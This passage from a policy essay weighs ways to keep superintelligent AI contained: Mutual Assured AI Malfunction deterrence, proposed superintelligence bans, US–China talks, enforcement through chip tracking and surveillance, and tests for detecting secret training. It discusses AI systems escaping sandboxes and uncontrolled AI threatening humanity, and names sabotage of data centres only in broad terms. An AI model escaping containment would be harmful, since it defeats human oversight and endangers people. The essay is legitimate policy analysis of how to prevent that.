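For rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. If an American project were close to superintelligence, China would have reason to fear it, because an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone and an obedient one might let the United States dominate China. China could respond by bribing an insider to tamper with the training, hacking the data centre's cooling system or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe that this threat of sabotage already exists, and that neither country will race for dominance if it expects the other to wreck its project.

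This could restrain a competitor that no foreign court can reach, but it also threatens careful developers. A perfect sandbox would remove China's fear that the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence, but not its fear of what they would do with one they controlled. An attack on the software around the model might even damage the sandbox.

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets. Inspections could also cover sandboxes, which would let careful developers prove that they use them. I think inspection is the most useful part of the scheme for containment, although AI inspectors are still speculative.

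Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas a country that sabotages a rival's AI project attacks first, because of something the rival is building at home. That is closer to Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger and more secret programme to build nuclear weapons. A sabotaged AI project might likewise continue in secret, where nobody could inspect its sandbox.

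Deterrence also works poorly against malicious groups, which may not care about reprisals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and rely instead on restricting what such groups can obtain.

### Banning superintelligence

Some politicians would rather prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House version would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had made safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The ban on superintelligence would continue after the pause. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’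 ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A British MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill for a similar ban that month. Neither country had enacted a ban by early December.

Prison deters a reckless executive much more than a $1 million fine does. The pause would also cover careless developers who did not realise how dangerous their system was, because it depends on the amount of computing and not on their opinion of the risk. The ban is harder to apply. The House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in most fields or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Somebody would probably have to test a new system to find out whether it could do that, and they would need a sandbox to test it safely.

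If everybody obeyed a ban, there would be no superintelligence to contain. If only careful developers obeyed, the ban would remove the risk of their sandboxes failing, but it would not stop the unconstrained developers, as Vinge predicted. It would also deprive everyone of any defences the careful developers might have designed with a contained AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary international halt to fail because armies want the dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking. They think that even a treaty would be ineffective without a way to verify compliance, since each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a good objection to a treaty based on trust, but a weaker one to bans in general, because their own methods of tracking chips and inspecting data centres would also help to verify a treaty.

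### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were also meant for sharing good methods of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

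Shared testing methods could help careless developers in both countries build better sandboxes. If an AI escaped, one country could use the incident channel to alert the other, which might be able to shut down computers the AI was using. The channel would also make it easier for a government to explain that an attack had come from an escaped AI and not from the government itself.

But the dialogue has produced no published duty to contain AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that even this did not appear in any written statement. At about the same time, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

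### Whether the rules have to be global

Schneier objects that AI controls would have to be global to work, since anything forbidden in one country can continue in another. The table shows how far each measure applies to the four kinds of unconstrained developer.

| Measure | Malicious | Careless | Competing | Thieves and downloaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Hardly | If they sell in the EU | If they sell in the EU | Only before weights spread |
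| Illinois SB 315 | Hardly | Audits for large companies only | Weakly, as fines are low | Hardly |
| White House accord | No | Signatories only | Signatories only | Hardly |
| Chip controls | If they need to train a model | If they cannot get chips | Mainly slows them | Weakly, as few chips are enough |
| Threat of sabotage | Only if someone finds the project | Possibly | Mainly governments | No |
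| US ban | Only if caught | In the US | In the US | Could prevent new US releases |
| US–China dialogue | No | Through shared testing methods | Only if it leads to binding rules | No |

Schneier is right about models that people can already download. He would also be right about superintelligence if somebody outside the rules were certain to build an uncontained system and a single such system were certain to be fatal.

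Otherwise, a rule can help without being universal. In the earlier model with four careful projects and five unconstrained ones, getting two of the five to use sandboxes would lower the total risk from 45.5% to 35.4%. Most of the companies that can train a leading model today are American or Chinese, so a rule could reach most of them without covering almost 200 countries. If the American and Chinese governments both required sandboxes and enforced the rule, the largest remaining groups would be secret projects, including the governments' own, and people with stolen or published weights.

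A rule that covers only some developers is much less useful if those developers would have used a sandbox anyway. It could be harmful if it slowed them down enough for a reckless rival to take the lead. So the number of signatories or countries is a poor measure of success. A rule that covered only three companies would be worth having if it changed what the most reckless of them did.

### Surveillance and power

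Enforcement can also create dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend background checks on AI researchers, and want governments to help companies share information about dismissed employees whom they consider serious security risks. An innocent researcher flagged in this way might never find another job in the field. Some opponents of chip controls claim that the controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible. Hendrycks and colleagues call the hands-off policy that these opponents favour neither credible nor coherent.

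The worry that governments would abuse the power to deactivate chips has been dismissed too quickly. A government that can deactivate chips remotely could use this power against a political opponent's company or an uncooperative ally. It could also forbid everyone else to build a superintelligence and then build one itself. Even an excellent sandbox would not stop that government from using the AI's answers to oppress people. Splitting the authority to deactivate chips among several countries, or between a regulator and the courts, would reduce this danger but slow enforcement.

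The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many chips it takes to train and run a superintelligence. Counting chips in a few hundred large data centres would hardly intrude on anyone's private life, and a chip that reports which country it is in reveals little about what its owner is doing. If a superintelligence could run on a few dozen chips, inspectors would need to look inside ordinary offices. If it could run on a home computer, reliable enforcement might require something like the "high-tech panopticon" that Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Many people would reasonably prefer some risk of catastrophe to living like that.

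### How to find out

Governments could test whether they can detect secret training. One team would set up a hidden data centre with a known number of chips, and another would try to find it from satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. By repeating this with smaller and smaller sites, governments would learn the smallest size that inspectors can reliably detect. They could also try to locate every advanced chip sold in a given year and publish the share they could not find.

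How useful these results are depends on how many chips a dangerous system requires. If inspectors could find almost any site with 1,000 chips, and training a superintelligence took at least 10,000, governments willing to act could probably stop most developers from training one in secret. If training took only 500, or if somebody had published the weights, they probably could not.

Willingness is harder to test in advance. If the European Commission ordered a major company to restrict a profitable model and the company obeyed, that would be good evidence. So would an Illinois audit that led a company to repair its sandbox. The best evidence would be for the United States and China to agree to let inspectors into each other's largest data centres, and then for the government responsible to shut down an uncontained system that the inspectors found.
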